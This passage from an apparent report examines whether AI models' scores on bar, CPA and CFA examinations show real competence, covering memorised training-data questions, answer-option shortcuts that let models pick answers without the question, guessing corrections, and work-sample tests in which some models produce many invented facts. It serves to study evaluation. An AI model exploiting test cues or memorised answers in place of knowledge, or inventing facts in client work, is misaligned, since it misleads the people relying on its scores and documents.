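Questions can also enter the training data through academic datasets. In a livestream, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman showed GPT-4 calculating a couple's taxes. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, reports that the example came from an academic dataset and that GPT-4 still got the calculations wrong. Having a question in the training data evidently does not guarantee a right answer.

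Some exposure is just study. The training data probably include the statute on merchants' offers and several textbook chapters about it. Nobody should want to remove these, because any adviser ought to have read them, and they would help as much with a new question on the rule as with an old one. A copied question mainly helps a model answer that same question. If a forum post contains the question about the dealer's ten drills, word for word, with the answer, a model that remembers the post can pick the right option without knowing any law. If the post instead describes a florist who promises to hold an offer of roses open, the model still has to notice that the two promises are alike, which takes a little legal reasoning.

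### What seen questions do to a score

Let s be the share of questions that a model has seen, a its accuracy on those, and b its accuracy on new ones. Its score is

s·a + (1 − s)·b

and contamination has raised that score by s(a − b). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has seen 30% of the questions and gets 98% of them right, but gets only 70% of the rest. Its score is 0.30 × 98 + 0.70 × 70 = 78.4%. If the passing score is 75%, the model passes, although it would fail a paper made of new questions. It would have passed after seeing only 18% of the questions, or 36 on a paper of 200.

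A model gains less from having already seen some of the questions if it would do well on new ones anyway. In this table, the model has again seen 30% of the exam paper and gets 98% of that part right.

| Accuracy on new questions (invented) | Score on the contaminated paper | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 8.4 |
| 80% | 85.4% | 5.4 |
| 90% | 92.4% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 95.9% | 0.9 |

By the same formula, if a model answers 98% of seen questions correctly and 70% of unseen ones, the 1.88% seen share from the matches between KMMLU and FineWeb2 adds only about half a percentage point to its score. But that share includes only copies that a text search can find.

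### Searching for copies

OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the examination questions used in its 2023 report on the model. It removed spaces and symbols from both, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and looked for them in the training data. If any string matched, OpenAI discarded the question and recalculated the score.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil, called this method brittle because it misses a question if someone has changed the names and numbers. Fifty characters is only about ten words, so changing ten drills to twelve saws and naming the dealer could easily alter all three strings and prevent a match. The search can also produce false positives, because a question that quotes a statute will match the statute even if nobody ever posted the question.

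Narayanan and Kapoor suggested using embedding distance, which measures how close two passages are in meaning. This can catch paraphrases, but someone has to decide how close is too close, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede there is no objective answer. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the question about the florist's roses is a copy of the one about the dealer's drills or a fair exercise on the same rule.

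Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Hong and colleagues compared KMMLU-Pro, their benchmark of Korean licensing questions, with FineWeb2, a public web dataset. They found no matches and called the benchmark free of contamination. That conclusion is too strong, because a developer may have used pages that FineWeb2 lacks, and the comparison would have missed paraphrased questions.

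### Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date on which its training data end. If the model does much better on questions from before that date than on later ones, it has probably memorised some of the earlier questions.

The best-known example involves programming. In 2023 Horace He pointed out that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, but none of ten recent easy ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest. It had no internet access, so it must have memorized the link.

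They could not repeat the test on the professional examinations OpenAI used, because they knew of no clean way to sort the questions by date. They assumed the bar examination was new, but only its written half was certain to be newer than the training cutoff.

Recent comparisons on legal questions show no such collapse. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) tested 13 models on 16,493 multiple-choice questions from Taiwanese examinations held between 2020 and 2024.

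| Model | Released | 2020 papers | 2024 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeze-7B | March 2024 | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81.3% | 80.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have seen the papers from every year, so we can learn little from its steady scores. The scores of Breeze-7B and Llama 3.1 are more informative because both models came out before the end of 2024 and cannot have seen all of that year's papers. They did as well on the 2024 papers as on those from 2020.

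Shin (2026), in *XLaw-JP-27B*, found much the same for the multiple-choice section of Japan's bar examination. The open model Qwen3.8-27B scored between 69 and 94 out of 175 on the papers from 2019 to 2023, with a mean of 83.4, and 88 on the 2026 paper. Scores on a single paper varied by 10 to 16 points between runs, so these results don't rule out a small effect. In medicine, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent fall in scores on the 2025 and 2026 licensing papers.

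A model may do worse on later questions because they are harder or because the law has changed, rather than because it had memorised the earlier ones. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing* (2026) reports that, among a set of law school examinations, OpenAI's o3 got its worst grade in administrative law. The Supreme Court had overruled the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, after o3's training cutoff, and a lawyer who had missed that ruling would also have done badly.

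The dates are also becoming less useful. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports stated cutoffs as late as June 2026 for Anthropic's current models and found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek's or Qwen's. A cutoff that late leaves only a few months of questions that are certainly new, and small samples give noisy results. *ORQA* (2026), a question bank covering many occupations, had this problem with the newest models.

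A stated cutoff may also cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then post-train the model on further material, which can be newer. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the pre-training data end in September 2025 and the post-training data in May 2026. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a study of a physics olympiad exam, therefore warns that contamination is possible whenever a test comes out before the model, whatever the stated cutoff.

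### Changing the figures

Researchers can also alter old questions. A model that has memorised the original answer will tend to get the new version wrong, while one that can apply the rule should do about as well as before.

*Reasoners or Translators* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) did this with SARA, the tax dataset behind OpenAI's livestream example. Each question gives the model an extract from the tax rules and a short description of a taxpayer. In one task the model judges whether a statement about the case is true, and in the other it calculates the tax. Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the figures in the cases by up to 30%, changed the figures in the rules, or did both, and used a logic program to calculate the new answers. The table shows the percentage correct on the original questions and with both sets of figures changed. The true-or-false columns cover only questions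 that involve a calculation.

| Model | True or false, original | True or false, changed | Exact tax, original | Exact tax, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 73 | 80 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 75 | 81 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 82 | 70 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 84 | 42 | 32 |

When only the cases or only the rules changed, GPT-5 scored 85% on the true-or-false questions, 13 points below its original score. Rewording alone made little difference. On questions that needed no calculation, GPT-5 scored 90% both before and after a paraphrase.

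Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflates the scores of leading models. GPT-5's score fell 25 points on the changed questions, but those questions may simply be harder. The false statements in them gave a tax figure within about 1 to 5% of the right one, so a rough estimate was no longer good enough to reject them. The exact-tax task avoids this problem because a near miss counts as wrong in both versions. On that task, GPT-5 lost only six points and Gemini 3 Pro eight, while GPT-4.1 lost ten. With about 100 questions, losses of this size could be partly due to chance.

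GPT-4.1's loss is awkward for the memory explanation, because it had shown much less sign of having seen the dataset. Kordjamshidi and colleagues measured exposure with a quiz in which a model had to pick the original wording of a SARA question from among close rewordings. They corrected for models' habit of favouring certain positions with the formula

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the model picked the original, and p_e is how often it picked the same position when the original was not an option. The lowest estimates were 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.8% for GPT-4.1.

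The quiz is clever because it needs no access to the training data. However, a capable model might pick out the original only because another model's rewordings sound slightly unnatural. A model that recognises a question also may not have memorised its answer.

The evidence from altered questions is thinner for accounting and investment examinations. *RealFin* (2026) tested small finance models on altered CFA and Chinese CPA questions. One, CFGPT2-7B, answered 75.2% of the CFA questions and 54.9% of the CPA questions correctly, but its reasoning was right only about 10% of the time. That is a good reason to distrust its answers, but it does not show that the model had memorised them, and leading models are far stronger.

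### Results on new papers

A newly written exam is the best test, if the model takes it before anyone publishes it. The mock Thai bar examination run by Akarajaradwong and colleagues met this condition, and three models passed it, though it had only three essays. The clearest drop on a new legal exam was GPT-4.1's, of 14.4 points on the Polish examination for the National Appeal Chamber, but memorization is only one possible cause.

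The best recent evidence on a leading model comes from Japan's 2026 bar examination. Shin reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 173 out of 175 on the 2024 multiple-choice section and 171 on the 2026 one. The pass marks were 93 and 99. Human candidates in 2026 averaged 118.1, and the best scored 167, according to the Ministry of Justice's *令和８年司法試験（短答式試験）の結果* (2026). The model therefore scored about one percentage point lower on the new paper and still beat every human candidate.

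The 2026 paper became public in the middle of the year, around the latest cutoff Anthropic states for its current models, so copies had little or no time to get into the pre-training data. Later post-training could have included some. Testing an already released model on the day of the examination would remove that doubt. The result also covers only multiple choice, while Japanese candidates have to write essays as well.

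### Human candidates also rehearse

Defenders of these scores can reply that people also prepare with old questions. Law graduates pay schools such as LEC for this practice, and nobody thinks it makes their licences worthless.

A model that has practised on old exam papers can still be tested fairly on a new one. Shin trained Qwen3.8-27B on 150 of its own correct answers to bar questions from 2019 to 2023, along with 91 contract reviews. The model's average score rose from 111.8 to 115.0 on the 2024 paper and from 108.3 to 115.8 on the 2026 paper, with the same access to statutes and case summaries before and after training. The training material included neither paper, so the model had apparently learned something general from the old questions, as a student would.

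The comparison fails when the test uses the same questions that the model practised on. Any examiner would cancel the result of a person who had seen the paper in advance. People also cannot remember the answers to tens of thousands of questions, so they are better off learning the rules behind them, while a model may be able to memorise many of the answers.

Practice can also improve a model's examination scores without making it better at professional work. Shin's model was no better at reviewing contracts after its extra training. Before the training, its reviews covered 24% of the points on a checklist based on official commentary, compared with 22% afterwards.

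### How much contamination could explain

In law, contamination probably explains very little of the strongest models' scores. A model that relied on remembered answers should have done much worse on the 2026 Japanese paper, but Claude Opus 5.5 did almost exactly as well as before.

Contamination matters more for results close to the passing score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the Korean lawyers' examination with two correct answers to spare, on questions from an existing dataset. If just three of its correct answers were due to contamination, it would otherwise have failed.

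The CFA results are harder to judge. Patel and colleagues describe their mock papers as proprietary, paywalled and relatively new, but cannot rule out that paraphrases or discussions of the questions had reached public training data. Their Level I papers came from a 2024 practice pack, and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which scored 97.6% on them, came out in November 2025. A model that could answer only 70% of new questions would need to have memorised the answers to 92% of the questions to reach that score. Scattered forum posts could hardly reveal that many answers, though a leaked copy of the whole pack could.

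Patel and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4, released before the 2024 pack went on sale. When it gave only answers, it scored 73.3% on the pack's Level I papers, against 73.2% in an earlier study that used another company's 2023 papers. Unless the pack reused old questions, GPT-4 did not need to have seen the pack's questions to get that score. This result does not settle how the newer models reached 97%, but testing them on a new Level I paper would.

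In accounting, nobody appears to have published a result on a newly written CPA exam. The reported passes were mostly on questions from commercial review courses, which developers could have bought or collected from the web. The AICPA could produce such a result cheaply by testing a few leading models on a new set of questions, including simulations, before any candidate sees them.

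## Can models choose the right option without the knowledge?

A newly written exam rules out memorised answers, but its multiple-choice questions still list the right answer among the options. A test-taker can sometimes pick it out without knowing the subject. An answer-pattern shortcut is a cue in the options or wording that makes this possible.

### Four shortcuts in one question

An invented accounting question shows the main ways a model can choose the right option without the knowledge. A company pays $12,000 in advance on 1 October for a year's insurance, and its accounting year ends on 31 December. How should it report the payment in that year's accounts?

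- A. As an expense of $12,000.
- B. As a liability of $9,000.
- C. As an expense of $3,000 for the three months of cover already used, with the remaining $9,000 as a prepaid asset.
- D. Entirely as an expense, because a cash payment is always an expense.

The answer is C, and someone who knows no accounting could find it in several ways. C is by far the longest option, and question writers often add detail to the right answer so that nobody can dispute it. D contains the word "always", and sweeping statements are usually wrong.

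A and D also mean the same thing. Only one option can be right, so a test-taker can eliminate both and has an even chance between B and C.

The phrase "in advance" in the question points to "prepaid" in option C. A model trained on text where "insurance" and "prepaid" often appear together may pick C without understanding what an asset is. A test-taker who always chooses the third option when in doubt will also get this question right by luck, but that habit raises a score only if the right answer is third more often than it is in other positions.

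### Showing only the options

The most direct test for shortcuts is to hide the question and show the model only the options. If there are four options and they contain no cues to the answer, the model should get about 25% right.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran this test on four open models, now obsolete, using three sets of general questions on school science, academic subjects and everyday situations. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter, by up to 33 percentage points. The biggest gain came on the one set where people had written the right answers and a model had written the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed many of the answers. On the other two sets, the models did worse when they had to judge each option separately, which suggests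 that they were comparing the options.

The closest evidence on professional questions and 2026 models comes from Ukraine, which publishes the questions it uses to test candidates for its appeal courts. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) collects 11,990 of them, each with four options. Crude cues score only slightly above the 25% expected from random guessing. Always choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, and always choosing the one with the most words scores 30.1%.

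Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right option 38.3% of the time when shown only the options. Ovcharov showed it each set of options eight times in random order, and it chose correctly every time for 1,419 questions. Random guessing would be expected to do this for fewer than one question. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku got right at least five times and gave other models only the options for the remaining 8,128.

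| Model | Score with options only | Score expected from position habit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% |

The last column shows what each model would score from its preference for certain letters alone. Llama 3.1 8B answered A to 92% of the questions, and A is correct for 29% of them, which can explain why it scored slightly above chance. The first four models in the table clearly drew on the content of the options. The others that Ovcharov tested scored at most about three points above what their letter preferences alone would give.

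Removing the questions that one model could guess therefore did little to stop a stronger model from guessing. On a sample of the removed questions, GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% from the options alone, which implies about 60% across the whole set. Ovcharov found no evidence that memorised questions explain these results.

How well a model can answer without the question depends heavily on the format of the options. On 1,655 Swiss law questions from *LEXam* (2025), GPT-5.6 scored only 22.8% with the options alone and 80.8% when it was also given the questions. The options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

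### Moving the right option

Shuffling the options tests whether a model prefers certain positions, as small models often do. Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, gave two small models 200 practice bar examination questions and compared the letters they chose with the answer key. Llama 2 7B chose C too often, and Llama 3 8B chose both C and D too often. Training on other bar questions reduced these preferences.

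Shuffling the answer options makes little difference to the scores of stronger models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the law school admission test and found that shuffling had no meaningful effect. In medicine, *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025) reports that two models' scores changed by less than one percentage point.

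However, a model's average score can stay steady when the options are reordered even if the model strongly prefers one position. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that favours D gains as much on the questions where D is right as it loses on the others. Ovcharov therefore took 400 of the Ukrainian questions and put the right option in each of the four positions in turn, with the question still hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the right option came first and 65.0% when it came last.

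This method also separates the effect of an option's position from the effect of its content. If a model ignores the options' content, its accuracy when the answer is in a given position equals how often it picks that position. Those four shares add up to 100%, so the four accuracies must too. Sonnet's added up to 143% and GPT-5.6's to 201%, so both models were using the content. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for any position, and shuffling the options would not have revealed how much it could get from their content.

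### Replacing the right option

Another test replaces the right option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. In the insurance question, this would remove both the longest option and the word "prepaid". A model would have to rule out A, B and D.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this to 100 questions from MedQA, a question set based on the United States medical licensing examination. They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was right, and gave six models both versions. All six did worse on the altered questions. The table shows results for three of the models.

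| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. The other three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26.5 and 36.8 points, though the figures for individual models differ between the paper's text and its table.

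Bedi and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns, and recommend using models in clinics only in supporting roles under human oversight. The drops are large, but they have at least two other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that models have learned to avoid this kind of option. *None of the Others* (2025), which proposes the same substitution, notes that "none of the others" is common in real tests but is usually wrong. A model that used this pattern as a shortcut could lose marks on all 68 questions even if it knew the medicine.

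The altered questions are also harder. A doctor may need to recognise only one fact to choose the right treatment from a list, but must know something about each of three wrong treatments to reject them all. Doctors would probably lose marks too, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to models.

A fairer version includes the new option in every question and makes it right only some of the time. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) did this with general questions in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose the new option 58% of the time when it was right and 6% of the time when it was wrong. The model clearly did not favour the option, but the figures cannot show whether it missed the other 42% because it tended to avoid the option or because it lacked the knowledge.

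### Removing the options altogether

The most relevant test for a firm that wants to use a model is to remove the answer options, because clients do not supply any. Raman and colleagues compared 27 models with and without options, on questions about subjects such as mathematics, science and economics. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could see the options before they started reasoning. OpenAI's o3 scored 77% without options, much higher than most models.

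Part of that gap comes from legitimate help that the options give. They show a test-taker what kind of answer the examiner wants, and they can reveal a mistake. A model that mixed up the used and unused months in the insurance question would arrive at an expense of $9,000, find no such option and check its work. An accountant who makes the same mistake in a client's books has no list of options to reveal it.

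Free answers are hard to mark, which is the usual objection to removing the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving a second model the official answer and asking it only whether the first model's answer matches. The researchers tested this on mathematics problems, where a program can check which answers are correct. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, even a very small model's verdicts agreed with the program's at 0.97. Multiple-choice results on the same problems agreed at only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve without seeing the options.

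Matching works best when a question has one specific answer, as many accounting questions do. It would also work for the bar-style question about the dealer's ten drills. The model would have to state in its answer whether there is a contract and why, and the second model would check whether the answer mentioned the rule on merchants' signed promises.

### Correcting a score for guessing

If a tester has only a multiple-choice score, a standard formula can allow for guessing. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and gets a share c of the others right by guessing. Its score, p, is then k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives

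k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

With four options, blind guessing gives c = 25%, so a score of 80% becomes 0.55 / 0.75, or about 73%. If the model can score 45% from the options alone, it seems natural to use that figure for c. The same 80% then becomes 0.35 / 0.55, or about 64%.

The 64% is only a rough guide. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that can exploit a cue in the options does not necessarily do so when it is also given the question. It may use the cue only when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The formula should therefore use the model's options-only success rate on those questions, but the 45% is an average over all questions. The corrected score would be 71% if the rate on those questions were 30%, and 50% if it were 60%.

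The lower rate seems more likely if models often use knowledge of the subject to choose between the options, because they lack that knowledge on the questions they cannot answer.

The correction changes little for the strongest models. GPT-5.6 answered about 96% of the Ukrainian questions correctly when it could see them. Correcting for blind guessing puts the share of answers it knew at 95%, and correcting for the estimated 60% accuracy from the options alone puts it at 90%.

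Correcting only the model's score before comparing it with a passing score would also be unfair, because human candidates guess too and examiners do not deduct their lucky guesses. The comparison is biased only if models gain more from the options than people do. Ovcharov did not test lawyers on the options alone, so it is unclear whether they would do worse than GPT-5.6.

### When the options alone require knowledge

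Knowledge of the subject sometimes makes it possible to choose correctly without the question. An accountant who saw only the four options about insurance could work out most of the question. Three months' cover cost $3,000 and $9,000 remains, so the company must have paid for a year's cover three months before the accounts closed. The accountant would then choose C because it is the correct treatment.

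Models seem to do this too. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read 180 explanations that three models gave for their choices on school science questions when shown only the answer options. Some explanations relied on shallow cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, but more involved recalling facts, looking for patterns among the options or guessing the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then chose correctly and 9% if it chose wrongly. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, though these passed several checks for consistency.

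One question in the Ukrainian set asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The options include performing "minor everyday transactions" and "various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code, so a model that picks it without seeing the question may well have learned the code. That does not show the model would recall the rule when a parent asks whether a shop must take back a child's purchase.

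Defenders of examinations can also reply that professional examiners train question writers to remove obvious cues. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) checked 12 sets of questions against 19 rules that educators use, such as making every wrong option plausible and avoiding grammatical giveaways. Sets taken from student examinations broke far fewer rules than those written by crowdworkers or generated by models. They also found that leading models could answer about 12% of the questions in MMLU, a large collection drawn from examinations, from the options alone and without working out what the question was.

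The Ukrainian results suggest that this training is effective against crude cues such as the length of an option. It is less effective against a model with enough legal knowledge to pick out the option that sounds like a real rule.

It is unclear how far this applies to the three American examinations. Results from options-only, shuffling or replacement tests on CPA or CFA questions are hard to find, if they exist. For the bar examination, the closest published evidence seems to be Fernandes and colleagues' count of the answer letters chosen by two small, outdated models.

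Bar questions may well give away less than the Ukrainian ones, because their wrong options can be real rules that are wrong only because they don't fit the facts, as in the question about the drills. But an option that mentions a merchant's signed promise is still a hint. Examiners seldom mention an exception without a reason, so a strong model might guess that the question is about this one.

Written-response questions avoid this problem because they have no options to choose from. When Patel and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Pro CFA Level III papers, it scored higher on the written questions than on the multiple-choice ones, though a model marked the written answers. Gemini therefore probably did not rely mainly on cues in the options.

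## Do models that pass also do professional work well?

Even a brand-new examination with only written answers would not settle a firm's main question, which is whether a model can produce contracts, tax returns and valuations that a client can use. The obvious test is to give many models with known examination scores the same realistic jobs and see whether the higher scorers do better work. A set of such jobs, judged by the standards that apply to the finished work, is called a work-sample test.

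Nobody appears to have published a comparison of models' results on the bar, CPA or CFA examinations with the quality of their professional work. But researchers have compared work-sample tests with academic ones, and several companies have tested models on legal, accounting and financial work.

### Test scores and work across many models

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard on which one company, Artificial Analysis, runs every model under the same conditions. Eight of the twelve tests cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. The other four are proxies for paid work or multi-step jobs. Across the 96 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve tests, the average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.79. The work tests correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with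 each other.

This is good evidence that models that answer hard questions well also tend to do professional work well. The correlation is much stronger than the one between Nevada lawyers' bar scores and judges' ratings, which was about 0.35 at most.

Part of it, though, is just progress over time. Newer models are better at nearly everything, and release date explained about half of the variation in the factor that the twelve tests share (R² = 0.505). A partial correlation estimates how closely two tests would agree among models of the same age:

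r_xy·d = (r_xy − r_xd·r_yd) / √((1 − r_xd²)(1 − r_yd²))

Here x and y are the tests and d is the release date. If both tests were as strongly correlated with the date as the shared factor is, the result would be (0.79 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.58. Single tests are probably less correlated with it, so the true figure may be higher. Test scores can therefore still help a firm choose between models released in the same month, but less than they would if the correlation among those models were 0.79.

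*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares models' scores on a generated test for each occupation with their results on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. The average correlation was 0.67. In most comparisons, the occupation's own test predicted GDPval results at least as well as a general test did, which gives mild support for using a profession's own examination. But the study covered only ten models, according to Zhu, so the correlation for any one occupation is very imprecise.

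### Why near-perfect scores cannot rank the best models

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and their scores are too similar to tell apart statistically. Multiple-choice professional examinations are at or near this point. Claude Opus 5.5 got 171 of 175 questions right on Japan's 2026 bar paper, and Gemini 3.0 Pro got 97.6% on CFA Level I.

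When models score close to full marks, the real differences between them become very small, but the effect of luck on individual questions does not shrink as fast. The table compares two groups of models on a 200-question examination. The averages, the spreads and the true correlation of 0.7 are invented.

| Invented example | All models | Leading models only |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 97% |
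| Standard deviation of true scores | 15 points | 1 point |
| Typical error from luck | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Reliability | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Observed correlation with quality of work, if the true one is 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The typical error in a model's score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average score and n is the number of questions. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance. Because of luck, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Even the true correlation would probably be lower among the leading models, because of the range restriction that also affects studies of lawyers.

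Something like this has already happened to LegalBench, a large set of legal reasoning questions that models answer much as they would a licensing examination. On 1 October 2026, the top 38 models scored within 4.5 percentage points of each other, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. Fourteen of them also have scores for finance work in *DAYJOB*, a set of work-sample tests from Surge AI, which supplies AI training data. The table shows seven of the fourteen.

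| Model | LegalBench questions | Finance work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 18.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.0% | 4.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.4% | 26.5% |

Across all fourteen models, the rank correlation is about 0.17, but with so few models the true figure could be between about −0.4 and 0.6. The correlation is probably weak mainly because LegalBench scores fall in a narrow range. The difference in field between legal questions and finance work may also contribute, but Zhu's tests were at least as varied and correlated at 0.79.

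Gemini 3.0 Pro passed all three CFA levels, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.3% on a test of finance work. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score on that test, at 42.5%. Patel and colleagues did not give the CFA papers to Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5.5, but both would almost certainly pass. A pass therefore does not show whether a model can complete a good part of this work or almost none of it.

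### Answers that experts prefer to their colleagues'

Some studies of models' work are much more favourable. Stone, Salinas and colleagues, in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked 16 American law professors to write and answer 40 questions that students in a contracts course might ask. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the models' answers in 75% of 2,918 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful, meaning that they might mislead or confuse a student. The models did about as well as the best professor.

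The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. Current models would probably do better. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that the researchers matched the models' answers to the professors' in length and structure, so the models did not win just by writing more.

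The judges were experts in the subject, and they found the AI's answers better and less often harmful, so the result is hard to attribute to fluent writing. But advising clients differs from answering students, because clients often don't know which facts matter. The professors also had no client whose money depended on the answer. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, said the researchers were not advocating wholesale adoption of AI tutors and that how best to use them was still an open question.

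Legal research is closer to practice than exams are. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests models, compared several AI tools with lawyers on research questions. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, every tool did better than the lawyers, and ChatGPT did almost as well as the specialised legal products. The leading vendors of such products did not take part.

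*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that the specialised tools had trouble checking one statute in all 50 states. This surprised Vals AI's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, because a program can check each state in turn without getting tired. He suggested that some tools had outdated data or did not cover every state.

### Drafting legal documents

Harvey, a legal AI company, has built 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice. In a similar public example, the model reads the contracts of a company about to be bought, finds the clauses that a change of owner would trigger, and writes a report for the deal team. For Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, three other models judge each document against a list of criteria. A document gets credit only if it meets all of them and contains no material hallucination, meaning an invented statement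 that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. These are some results from late 2026.

| System | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.8% | 0.74 | 9.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

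Astra for Law meets 94% of the criteria but completes only 21% of the tasks, so it looks much closer to ready for use on the first measure than on the second. As an invented example, if each task has 30 criteria and the system has the same independent chance of meeting each one, a 94.4% chance means it meets all 30 in 18% of tasks. That rises to 55% of tasks with a 98% chance and 74% with a 99% chance. Fairly small improvements could therefore raise the completion rate a lot. How much the misses matter depends on what they are. A report that leaves out a minor contract is easy to fix, but one that misses a lender's right to demand immediate repayment could ruin the deal.

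Muse Spark 1.3 met more criteria than any other system in the table but produced more than one material hallucination per task. A lawyer who checked its reports only for completeness would have been satisfied with them.

These counts are also the best recent evidence in law on how often models invent things, although they probably measure invented facts better than invented cases, since the graders compare each document with the files supplied for the task. Invented cases do reach the courts, and three lawyers in Wyoming were sanctioned over them. Sanctions are a poor measure of how often this happens, because judges and opponents catch only some of the false citations and nobody counts the AI-assisted filings whose citations are all real. If invented cases follow the same pattern as invented facts, the risk depends heavily on the model. Across 33 tasks, Astra for Law made about one material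 hallucination and Muse Spark 1.3 made about 55.

A multiple-choice examination cannot test for this weakness because candidates never have to supply a citation. In the written part of the Polish examination, only the human examiners noticed it.

### Helping people with legal problems

Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on problems that people might take to a legal-aid office. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes 252 published scenarios under the law of six American states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the tested model could search the web and ask questions. An automated judge then compared each conversation with criteria written by experts.

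The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for directing the person to a particular service, such as a local legal-aid group or a court's self-help centre. Most models named a national directory instead, which leaves the person to work out which listed organisation serves their area. Qwen 3.8 Max had the best overall score, 76.37%, which was below the 80% that Vals AI had set as the threshold for a dependable first contact.

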